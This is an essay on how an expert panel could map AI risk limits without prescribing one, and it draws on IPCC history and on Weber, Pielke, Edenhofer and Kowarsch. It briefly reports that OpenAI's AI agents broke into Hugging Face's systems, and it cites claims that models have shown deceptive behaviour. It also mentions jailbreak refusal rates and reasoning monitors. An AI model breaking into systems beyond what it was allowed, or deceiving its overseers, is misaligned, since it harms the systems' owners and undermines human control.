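# Conditional pathway mapping: how an expert panel could compare AI risk limits without choosing one

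## Who sets AI risk limits, and what assessment panels do

Conditional pathway mapping lets a group of experts advise on a risk without deciding how much of it a society should accept. The experts take several possible limits, such as 1.5°C and 2°C of global warming, and work out which measures would keep within each one, on what assumptions and at what cost. Governments or other decision-makers then choose. Researchers associated with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, developed the idea. It may also be useful for artificial intelligence, where companies and legislators have begun to set their own limits.

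Some AI limits prohibit a use outright. Others are conditional, and the most common of these is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer is to add stronger safeguards or halt. A safeguard here is any measure that reduces the harm a capable model can do, such as restricted access or tighter security.

### A capability threshold at work

OpenAI has kept a set of these thresholds since December 2023 in its Preparedness Framework. Its cybersecurity levels include High and, above that, Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended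 target and carry it out from start to finish.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply this definition to a model then called Astra. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but on 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Because of this doubt alone, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's files against theft, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

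OpenAI published the verdict on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its staff had first run Astra on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. They worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new version from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and in the process it found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete chain of attacks that took over the host computer when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

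Although the model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, and described it in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) as its first model at the Critical level. The company did change the conditions of release. At first, only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber functions, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In the company's own tests of attempts to get around the model's rules, it refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task. The company had paused some training runs for two weeks, but it attributed that pause to a separate incident, in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

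Much of this procedure depends on judgement. "Many" systems and "hardened" targets are not defined numerically, so two careful evaluators could interpret them differently. OpenAI committed to letting government agencies and some outside safety organisations test the model, but OpenAI itself wrote the definition, decided whether Astra met it, and judged the remaining risk low enough for release. Outsiders also cannot tell from the definition what a stricter or looser limit would have prevented, or what it would have sacrificed.

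### Who sets limits today

Legislators have mostly preferred a quantity that they can count. A compute threshold is a limit in terms of the amount of computation that goes into training a model, measured in single arithmetic operations. The sum is simple:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁵ in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116 days. A developer can make this calculation before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once training is under way. But computation is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets through models it was meant to catch.

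The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer may contest this, and the European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

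| Who sets the limit | What form it takes | What follows | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, in their own frameworks | Capability thresholds | The company adds safeguards, or delays or restricts release | The company |
| European Union, in the AI Act | Compute: more than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | The Commission, for the figure; EU legislators, for the rest |
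| US states, such as California | Compute: more than 10²⁶ operations, plus a revenue test | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State legislators |
| Campaigners for international red lines | Prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours, still to be negotiated | Nothing yet | Governments, by agreement |

The compute figures determine which developers have duties, but largely leave open how dangerous a model may become before someone must restrict it. California's law, for instance, requires large developers to explain how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the level. As of 2026, developers therefore mostly set their own risk limits.

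AI companies can also rewrite the risk limits they set for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 of the policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reason for this besides the commercial one, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But the change means that outsiders cannot treat a company's limit as fixed, and that its strictness depends partly on what other companies do.

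That difficulty is one argument for limits that apply to everyone. In September 2025 Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines with robust enforcement. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed it at the launch, according to the OECD's AI policy site, and the list of individuals later passed 300. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples include giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. They do not endorse any particular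 line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

With about five weeks of 2026 left, governments did not appear close to any such agreement. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within the next year, a timetable that extends past the campaigners' deadline. AFP judged international regulation to be "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead, in a report published as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's call to action was for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). On 24 November, Guterres urged the Security Council to work towards common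 baselines for the most advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Progress on single red lines has been no faster. The organisers' list of examples includes autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations on them to begin in 2026. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva on 21 November instead gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord and made no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others. On AI more broadly, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, as quoted in *World leaders call for stronger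 AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026).

The closest proposal to an international capability threshold dates from the same week. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a call endorsed by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa. They want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The call is not binding and names no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and neither the United States nor China signed it. If governments ever build such an institution, they will have to decide where to set the thresholds, and they will need some account of what each choice would mean in practice.

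### What an assessment panel does

Governments facing a technical question like this often turn to an assessment panel, a group of experts with a mandate to review and summarise the research. Its members read published research, judge how far the findings agree and how strong the evidence is, and write a report that non-specialists can use. They do not normally run their own experiments.

The IPCC is the best-known example and the usual model for the others. The UN General Assembly established it by a resolution of 6 December 1988, under the auspices of the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, according to *Why the Need for This Book?*, Hulme and De Pryck's introduction to a critical study of the panel. It has since completed six rounds of assessment. Its three working groups cover the physical science of the climate (Working Group I), the effects of climate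 change and how societies can adapt to them (Working Group II), and mitigation, which means cutting emissions and removing greenhouse gases from the air (Working Group III).

Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate candidates for authorship. Researchers, most of them unpaid for this task, then write the chapters. Other experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and the authors must answer the comments. The authors then condense the report's many hundreds of pages into a short Summary for Policymakers, which they and government delegates review line by line in a joint meeting. The delegates can change the wording, but the authors have to confirm that each sentence still agrees with the chapters. When governments approve the summary, they accept its scientific content, which makes it hard for any of them to dispute the findings later.

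The IPCC describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Its authors may report how much emissions would have to fall to keep warming below 2°C, but they may not tell governments to adopt that limit or to meet it with a carbon tax.

At first, the IPCC did not separate assessment from policymaking as clearly. In its first round, from 1988 to 1990, participants in Working Group III debated the policy options themselves, and for a short time the IPCC was the main international forum for the politics of climate change as well as the science. Several developing countries objected to a climate treaty taking shape there, because experts from rich countries heavily outnumbered theirs on the panel. In 1990 the UN therefore set up a separate negotiating committee, which drafted the Framework Convention on Climate Change that governments adopted in 1992. The IPCC then came to present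 itself more firmly as a scientific body. By its second report, in 1995, Working Group III was called "Economic and Social Dimensions of Climate Change" and assessed published research. Its subject became mitigation with the third report, in 2001.

The formula did not end the arguments, and some of the sharpest were about limits. The convention commits governments to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define how much warming is dangerous. For the 2001 report, a chapter team in Working Group II drew a diagram, now known as the "burning embers", whose coloured bars deepen towards red as warming increases, to show where the team judged that different kinds of damage set in. They meant it to help governments reach their own view of what counts as dangerous. A reviewer for the US government objected that even suggesting there was enough evidence for such a view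 came too close to prescription. Other reviewers thought the diagram placed the danger at far too high a temperature. In the following round, a German reviewer wanted the chapter to deal more directly with 2°C, which was gaining ground as a political target, while an American reviewer found the whole chapter too normative. In 2014, when authors proposed relating the figure to the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, British delegates, supported by Slovenia, asked them to remove the dotted lines so that it would look scientifically neutral.

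These disputes were all about how close a panel may come to recommending a limit. Nobody involved thought that the IPCC should choose one, and it never has. Governments settled on "well below 2°C", with efforts towards 1.5°C, in the Paris Agreement of 2015. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI. An AI panel under the same rule could not tell governments where to put a capability threshold, but could it still tell them something useful about the thresholds they might choose?

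## Informing, mapping and prescribing: three kinds of statement

A panel that is not allowed to recommend a capability threshold can still describe what each possible threshold would involve. Readers can check whether it has recommended one anyway by looking at the form of its sentences. The table gives three forms with invented examples, where T is a dangerous ability of an AI model.

| Role | What the panel asserts | About climate | About AI |
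|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | X is likely, with this confidence | Heatwaves will very likely become more frequent as the world warms | Models trained next year will probably have ability T |
| Mapping | To keep within limit L, given goal G and assumptions A, people must take measures M at cost C (for several L) | To stay below 2°C as cheaply as possible, if carbon capture works at scale, countries must cut emissions by this much, at this cost | To keep ability T away from criminals, if nobody steals the model's files, developers must restrict access in these ways, at this cost |
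| Prescribing | Adopt L | Governments should hold warming to 2°C | Governments should ban the release of models with ability T |

Informing is the most familiar role. When IPCC authors call an outcome "likely", they mean it has a probability of at least 66%. They also rate their confidence, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Values affect their decision about how much evidence is enough, which philosophers discuss as "inductive risk", but the resulting statement still contains no instruction about what to do.

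A mapping statement has more parts. L is the candidate limit. G is whatever else people want, such as spending as little as possible or keeping food affordable. A stands for the assumptions, for instance that a technology will be ready by 2040. M is the set of measures and C their cost, which can include harm to other goals as well as money. In symbols:

(L and G and A) → (M and C)

One such sentence is a single entry in a map. To make the map, a panel needs entries for several limits, all with the same G and A. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether two entries differ because of the limits or the assumptions.

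The best-known description of this kind of work comes from the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's Working Group III, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. In *Cartography of pathways* (2015), they suggested that IPCC reports explore how the world would look at 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C of warming, with the costs, risks and side effects of each. They argued that researchers cannot settle which goal is right, because the question is political, but can add a great deal to the debate by working out the consequences of each goal.

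A mapping statement that a measure "must" be taken can easily be too strong. Researchers usually look for combinations of measures that keep within a limit, and finding one shows only that those measures are enough. To show that a measure is necessary, they would have to show that every route without it fails. A careful panel would therefore write "all the routes we examined include carbon capture" rather than "carbon capture is necessary".

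A panel cannot derive a prescription from mapping statements alone, however many it collects. Suppose it finds that limiting warming to 1.5°C costs more than limiting it to 2°C but prevents more damage. To conclude that governments should adopt the 1.5°C limit, someone must also judge that the damage prevented is worth the extra cost. People can disagree about that judgment while accepting every finding in the map.

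### Max Weber on means and ends

The idea that science can speak about means once someone else has supplied the end goes back at least to the German sociologist Max Weber. In 1904 he and his fellow editors had taken over a journal that published social research and also criticised legislation, and they had to explain how a scientific journal could do both. Weber's *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy* answered by setting out what researchers can do for someone pursuing an end. They can establish which means suit the end and estimate the chances of success, which may show that the end is hopeless under present conditions. They can work out the other effects of those means, and so what pursuing the end would sacrifice in other values. They can also spell out the ideals behind the end and check whether these are consistent. The person must then choose, according to conscience and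 a personal view of the world.

Weber added that inaction can also favour some values and reject others. By that reasoning, a map of AI limits should include the option of setting no limit.

Weber came very close to the conditional form in *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave to students in 1917. He said a teacher can tell you that if you want a certain end, you must also accept the side effects that experience shows will follow. When the only means available are ones you think wrong, the teacher can confront you with the choice between the end and the means. But Weber thought a teacher who makes that choice for you has become a demagogue.

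The 1904 essay also suggests a way to check a mapping statement. Weber wrote that a correct analysis of what follows from pursuing an ideal must convince even someone from another culture who rejects the ideal. A developer who thinks a threshold far too strict and a campaigner who thinks it too lax should therefore both accept the entry for it. If either can reject the entry only because their values differ, the panel has built a value judgement into its measures or costs.

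People sometimes seem to agree on an end and dispute only the means. Weber's examples included factory inspection and poor relief, and he warned that the agreement tends to vanish once the question becomes broader. The same could easily happen with AI limits. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help a novice build a biological weapon, but people will disagree about how many legitimate biologists a safeguard may turn away to prevent it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch doubt that facts and values separate as cleanly as Weber thought. In their "pragmatic-enlightened model", people judge ends and means together, by the consequences of the means.

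### What a map is easily mistaken for

A forecaster who writes that the world will warm by more than 2°C, or that some developer will cross a given threshold next year, is predicting what people will do. A mapping statement contains no such prediction, so a finding about what it would take to stay within 1.5°C is no less true if governments never try. This also means that events rarely test such findings. One of the few checks is to study the effects of existing government policies, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch complain that researchers understand these poorly.

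An economist can use much of the same information to calculate a single best limit. If B(L) is the money value of the harm that limit L prevents, and C(L) is its cost, the best limit is the one with the largest B(L) − C(L). To calculate this, the economist must value every harm in money and choose a discount rate, the rate at which a harm counts for less with each year that it lies in the future. The choice of rate can decide the result. Damage worth $100 billion a century from now counts as about $37 billion today at a rate of 1% (100 ÷ 1.01¹⁰⁰), but as only about $0.76 billion at 5%. A limit that prevents that damage and costs $10 billion today is therefore worth its cost at 1% but not at 5%.

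Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest that a single discount rate may be one of the values that some researchers wrongly treat as fixed. An economist who reports the best limit at several rates, without favouring any, has gone back to mapping, since each result holds only for people who accept the rate behind it. A panel also cannot solve the problem by recommending the middle limit. Weber warned that a compromise between parties has no better scientific standing than the most extreme position on either side.

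AI developers often use the words "if" and "then" in yet another sense. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, describes commitments to have particular protections in place if a model reaches a certain capability. In his main example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and must not even keep the model unless terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its files. Karnofsky writes that whether such a commitment is wise depends on the specifics of the risk, and he provisionally assumes that the benefits outweigh the downsides in his example. A mapping panel would have to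 investigate that assumption by comparing his tripwire with a lower and a higher one and estimating what each would prevent and what its downsides would be.

A mapping statement is a finding, which can be right or wrong. A commitment is a promise, or a rule if a regulator enforces it. The people who make a promise can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that, in the same revision, the company began presenting some of its measures, including the demanding security standard RAND Security Level 4, as recommendations for the whole industry. That change turned promises into prescriptions, but neither kind of statement is a finding about what a measure achieves or costs.

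Mapping comes closest to the role of honest broker, which the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set out in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist stays out of policy. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one. An honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify the choices or add to them, much as a travel website such as Expedia lists a traveller's options. Pielke thinks committees fill this last role better than individuals, because every individual has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant.

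Roughly speaking, Pielke's arbiters inform, his advocates prescribe and his brokers map. The match is only rough because Pielke classifies people by what they try to do to the range of choice, while informing, mapping and prescribing are kinds of statement. A campaign group can publish an accurate mapping statement about the one limit it favours, and an honest broker can list options without working out what any of them would require. The definition in Pielke's book, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, requires an effort to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" so that decision-makers can narrow it by their own values. A list of five AI thresholds might meet that definition, but it would not be a map until somebody had worked out the measures and costs for each threshold.

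### Hard cases

Many sentences in real reports are harder to place than the ones in the table. "2°C is safe" and "models below the Critical level are safe to release" look like informing, but both prescribe. Calling something safe means saying that its remaining risk is acceptable, and setting a limit means deciding how much risk to accept. A panel could instead report how likely some harm is at 2°C, or how often testers got a model to produce a working attack. Pielke calls people who present their advocacy as plain science "stealth issue advocates". Experts can do this without meaning to, because everyday words such as "risk", "vulnerability" and "efficiency" describe and evaluate at once, as Edenhofer and Kowarsch point out. But if a law has already defined "safe", say as less than a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, a panel that calls a limit safe is only informing, because it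 is reporting a measurement.

The statement "1.5°C can no longer be met" can mean two things. It can mean that, under stated assumptions, no set of measures would keep warming within the limit. This is mapping that finds no pathway, and Weber expressly allowed researchers to tell people that an end is out of reach. It can also mean that governments will not take the necessary measures, which is a forecast and therefore informing. A panel that confuses the two makes political unwillingness look like a physical barrier. Pielke writes that few experts believe the 1.5°C target is achievable, but does not say which claim they mean.

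Assumptions can also make a limit look easier to meet than it is. Mahony's *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* recounts a dispute that followed the IPCC's fifth round of reports. Oliver Geden, Kevin Anderson and others accused modellers of keeping temperature targets "achievable" on paper by assuming that speculative technologies would later remove carbon dioxide from the air.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines informing with prescribing. It asks readers to imagine commitments written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It claims that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and concludes that companies should pause. The claim that models have crossed the line is informing, and people can dispute it with evidence. The conclusion that companies should pause is prescribing, and it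 follows only for people who would have accepted the line in 2020. Whether a limit can still be met is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the limit governs. Now that OpenAI has built Astra, nobody can keep to a rule that no developer may ever build a model at OpenAI's Critical level, but a rule about who may use such a model is still possible.

"Holding warming to 2°C costs less than is often thought" is an incomplete mapping statement because it gives no assumptions and no other limits for comparison. The same is true of the equivalent statement about holding back AI models that are good at hacking. "Than is often thought" is a claim about people's opinions, which a survey could check. Either statement counts as mapping if the panel supplies the missing parts and is just as ready to report that a limit costs more than people think. A panel that reports only the limits that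 cost less than people think is making a recommendation through its choice of what to report.

Pielke objected to something similar at the UN climate conference in Baku in 2024. Jim Skea, the chair of the IPCC, said he would focus on the opportunities and benefits of near-term action, and later said that signing up to the Global Methane Pledge could bring rapid results. The second remark was conditional in form, since it linked a measure to a consequence, but Skea mentioned neither a cost nor an alternative. Pielke took it as promotion. The lapse is small in a speech, but the same sentence in a Summary for Policymakers would deserve his criticism.

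Whether a map with only one limit is a prescription depends on who chose the limit. If governments ask what 1.5°C would take, a panel that answers is like the technician in Weber's lecture, who is given the end by someone else. The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C is an example, which Mahony describes as very directly mandated and framed by policymakers. If the panel picks the limit itself, the map amounts to a prescription even if every entry is sound, because readers have nothing to compare it with. Weber told his students that a teacher who claims only to let the facts speak is pushing a political view in the least fair way there is. An AI panel would do this if it chose to describe only the safeguards for OpenAI's Critical level, because it would be treating one company's definition as the only one possible.

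A map that shows several limits but only one route to each can be almost as restrictive. Mahony cites an argument by Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen that the IPCC has been a "corridor-maker" as well as a mapmaker, because its models have narrowed people's ideas of how to reach a given goal.

Suppose an AI panel compares three thresholds for hacking ability. Developers would have to restrict a model when it can exploit known flaws, when it can find unknown ones, or only when it can carry out a whole attack alone. The panel lists the safeguards for all three but estimates the lost revenue only for the strictest, so readers see one expensive option and two that appear free. The panel has mapped one limit and only described the others, and the comparison favours the looser limits even if nobody intended it. The estimates may be missing because researchers have studied some limits more than others.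 In that case the panel should write "no estimate" in the gaps and, if it can, say roughly how large the missing costs are likely to be.

The IPCC has a version of this problem because separate working groups assess the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that the IPCC would have to merge the two groups to show both the damage and the cost for each limit. For now, the volume on mitigation covers the cost of a stricter limit in much more detail than the damage it prevents.

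### What "policy-neutral" can mean

In 2013 the IPCC described its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", claiming neutrality as well as a refusal to prescribe. In a 2017 paper, the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown called the claim of neutrality extremely misleading and argued that misunderstandings of it had harmed the panel's work and image. They proposed interpreting "policy-neutral" in a way that the IPCC could defend as an aim and that fits what it actually does. In Mahony's summary, which cites their paper, the IPCC will not tell governments what to do, only that something needs to be done and that there is a range of things they might do.

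On this reading, the IPCC is neutral about which action to take but not about whether to act. That position is easier to defend for climate than it would be for AI. The 1992 convention already commits governments to act on climate change, so the IPCC can take the need for action as given. Governments have made no comparable commitment on AI, so a panel that compared three capability thresholds but left out the option of having none would be deciding for them that a threshold is needed.

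Pielke's definition of neutrality is more demanding. In his view, a neutral IPCC would act as a science arbiter on factual questions and as an honest broker on policy questions, giving a full account of the costs, benefits and obstacles of each course of action. On energy, for example, it would discuss nuclear power, geothermal energy and natural gas alongside wind and solar.

Other readers may take "neutral" to mean that no values went into a report. For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that they upheld value-free science as an ideal to work towards. "Neutral" might also suggest that a report favours no policy in practice, which several critics deny is true of the IPCC. Geden et al. (2025) describe the IPCC as neutral in principle but able to lend legitimacy to particular courses of action. Mercure, Barker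 and Salas go further in *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking*, arguing that Working Group III's scenarios have been implicitly prescriptive.

Havstad and Brown advised future advisory bodies to be careful how they present their aims. An AI panel could follow that advice by promising to compare every limit, including no limit, on the same terms and to recommend none of them, instead of calling itself neutral. Readers could check whether it kept that promise.

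## The argument for experts as mapmakers

In April 2014 government delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's new report on mitigation, and they cut the parts they could not agree on. Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who headed the group's technical support unit, responded with a commentary in *Science*, "Mapmakers and navigators, facts and values". They asked for a clear distinction of roles, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where both men worked. Scientists would be the mapmakers, who assess the literature and develop pathways to alternative climate goals, and policymakers would be the navigators, who decide on the route.

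The image suggests a neat division in which experts supply the facts and politicians the values. Yet Edenhofer also said that the real challenge lay in the entanglement of facts and values. If the facts already contain values, how can the mapmakers leave the choice to the navigators? Edenhofer and Kowarsch took up that question a year later. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research always involves value judgements, so experts cannot offer neutral advice.
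2. People can judge a goal only by looking at what the means of reaching it would do.
3. A panel therefore cannot recommend a goal as if it were a technical result, but it should not treat the politicians' goal as fixed either.
4. Researchers can still study the consequences of the means reliably.
5. A panel should therefore work out several pathways, tied to rival political standpoints, and show the consequences of each.

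### Three models of expert advice

*Cartography of policy paths* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015), an earlier version of the same paper, starts from three models that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described in the 1960s. The models differ in who decides on goals and who decides on means.

In the technocratic model, experts recommend both the goals and the means, because the problems are supposedly too complex for politicians, who only turn the proposals into law. Economists might weigh the costs and benefits of different amounts of warming and conclude that 1.5°C is best. They would then recommend how to achieve it, perhaps with a great deal of nuclear power and bioenergy, and technology that reflects sunlight away from the Earth. Supporters assume either that science can do all this without ethical judgements or that society already agrees on the judgements it needs. Edenhofer and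 Kowarsch reply that even the scientists in Working Group III do not agree on those judgements. They also think the model invites abuse. A politician can cite the experts to present a contested decision as a necessity, and a scientist with a favourite policy can present it as the only option. When the policy fails, its designers can blame the politicians for carrying it out badly. They write that few people defend the technocratic model openly, but many still practise it.

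In the decisionist model, politicians set the goals and researchers look for the best means. In *Ausbruch aus dem stahlharten Gehäuse der Hörigkeit*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) explain that Max Weber wanted this division because he feared experts would keep telling parliaments there was no alternative, until lay people had no real decisions left. Reserving the choice of goals for non-experts would protect some of their freedom to decide. The IPCC's 2007 report on mitigation seems to have worked mainly this way, since it explored means without recommending a goal.

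Edenhofer and Kowarsch object that this division works only if the means have no side effects. A side effect may give people a reason to reconsider the goal, but the model leaves no room to discuss this because it treats goals as a matter of taste. They add that this view of values tempts scientists into the technocratic model. If values are only preferences, nobody can win a public argument by appealing to them, so a scientist who cares about the outcome has a motive to disguise values as technical necessities.

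In the pragmatic model, researchers, politicians and the public settle goals and means together, in a discussion with fair rules. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think this is by far the most promising of the three models, but they complain that its supporters say much about procedure and little about what researchers can contribute, and often fail to explain why anyone should trust research that involves value judgments. Edenhofer and Kowarsch's own "pragmatic-enlightened model" is a version of the pragmatic model that fills those gaps.

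### How values enter research

The most general argument for the first premise comes from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Data alone never settle which theory is right, so scientists also compare theories by their consistency, coherence and simplicity, which are values. Hardly anyone thinks these values are mere taste. Edenhofer and Kowarsch write that a biologist who prefers evolution to intelligent design would be deeply insulted to hear that it simply appeals to her more. Putnam concludes that if people can argue rationally about these values, they can argue rationally about ethical ones too. Edenhofer and Kowarsch find this convincing, though they admit that not everyone does.

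Putnam's argument should not worry a panel. A preference for consistent theories does not favour any party or policy, so it gives nobody a reason to suspect a temperature projection of political bias. The two cases in the German chapter are more persuasive. In April 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, where earthquake experts on an official commission had advised residents to stay calm and stay home. An Italian court at first convicted the experts. On Edenhofer and Kowarsch's account, it blamed them for saying that an earthquake was unlikely without also saying how deadly one could be, not for failing to predict it. The advice to stay home depended on a judgement about how much risk of a disaster people should accept, although it sounded like seismology.

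The other case is a 2013 article in *The Economist*. It reported that a draft IPCC report had lowered an estimate of how much the world would eventually warm if the concentration of greenhouse gases doubled, and suggested that climate policy might therefore be less strict. Edenhofer and Kowarsch point out that targets for this century depend on a different quantity, the warming that occurs over the decades while the concentration is rising. They also say that no warming figure could support the conclusion by itself. The writer would have had to argue about the costs, benefits and risks of climate policy, and to admit the value judgements involved.

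In both cases, values entered when someone turned a finding into advice or chose which findings to pass on. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, but it is enough for the argument because a panel that recommends a limit does both.

### Bioenergy and the 2°C goal

Edenhofer and Kowarsch's main example most clearly illustrates the second premise, that people can judge a goal only through its means. Suppose governments want to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. They tax carbon and subsidise renewable energy, and companies respond by producing large amounts of bioenergy (energy from crops, wood and other plant matter). At first this seems to achieve the goal at the lowest cost.

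Researchers then trace the effects of growing energy crops. Farmers clear forest to grow them, or grow them on existing fields and clear forest elsewhere for food, and either way the clearing releases greenhouse gases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bioenergy replaces fossil fuels that would have emitted 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and that clearing land releases 2 billion tonnes a year. The net saving is 3 billion tonnes. Governments must cut the other 2 billion elsewhere, probably with more expensive measures, so limiting warming to 2°C costs more than first estimated.

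Energy crops also compete with food crops for land, which pushes up food prices. Nobody can subtract this effect in the same way, because affordable food was not part of the original goal and can't be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Someone has to add food security to the list of goals and decide how much it matters. Benefits such as cleaner air and more secure energy supplies belong on the list too.

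People who learn all this could limit bioenergy and pay more to reach 2°C by other means, protect forests and subsidise food, or give up 2°C for a looser goal. PIK's *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments* (2015), a press release on the paper, presents this as a choice for society, which must ask itself "what price it is willing to pay to reach the 2°C goal".

The same reasoning can also make a goal stricter. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say that opponents of ambitious climate policy have to ask themselves whether prosperity and freedom would survive the irreversible effects of the warming they are prepared to accept. A new finding may leave the goal unchanged and only lead people to say more exactly what they meant by it, for instance whether warming may exceed 2°C for a few decades as long as it later falls back.

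### Dewey's steps and the stages of an assessment

Edenhofer and Kowarsch base this reasoning on the American philosopher John Dewey. He was a pragmatist, which here means that he judged an idea by what happens when people act on it. Dewey thought that scientific and moral inquiry follow the same five steps, and the bioenergy example fits them:

1. People notice a problem, such as damage from a warming climate.
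2. They analyse its causes and say what would count as solving it. Here that means staying below 2°C at low cost.
3. They propose means, such as a carbon tax and subsidies.
4. They work out the likely consequences of those means, including side effects, and reconsider both the means and the goals.
5. After carrying out the policy, they check what it actually did and revise again.

A panel carries out the steps in three stages. In the first stage, researchers define the problem with the people it affects. If these people disagree, the panel sets out the competing definitions. In the second, the researchers identify possible means and study their consequences, again with outside help, because no group of academics knows everything that people value or fear. The panel then publishes its pathways. The public debate that follows and the politicians' decision are not part of the assessment, and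 the resulting law rarely matches any of the mapped pathways exactly. In the third stage, researchers study what the policy did, and the next assessment starts from their findings.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch need the third stage to support their claim that research can be both value-laden and reliable. They count a hypothesis as objective when acting on it repeatedly leads to the same consequences in similar situations. They do not claim that absolute certainty is possible, and they say researchers can only approximate objective knowledge on a question as complex as climate change. Their standard suits a measure that many countries have tried, such as a carbon tax, but it is much harder to apply to bioenergy on an untried scale, because there are no similar situations to compare. Some parts of a map will therefore be much more reliable than others, and a panel has to mark which ones.

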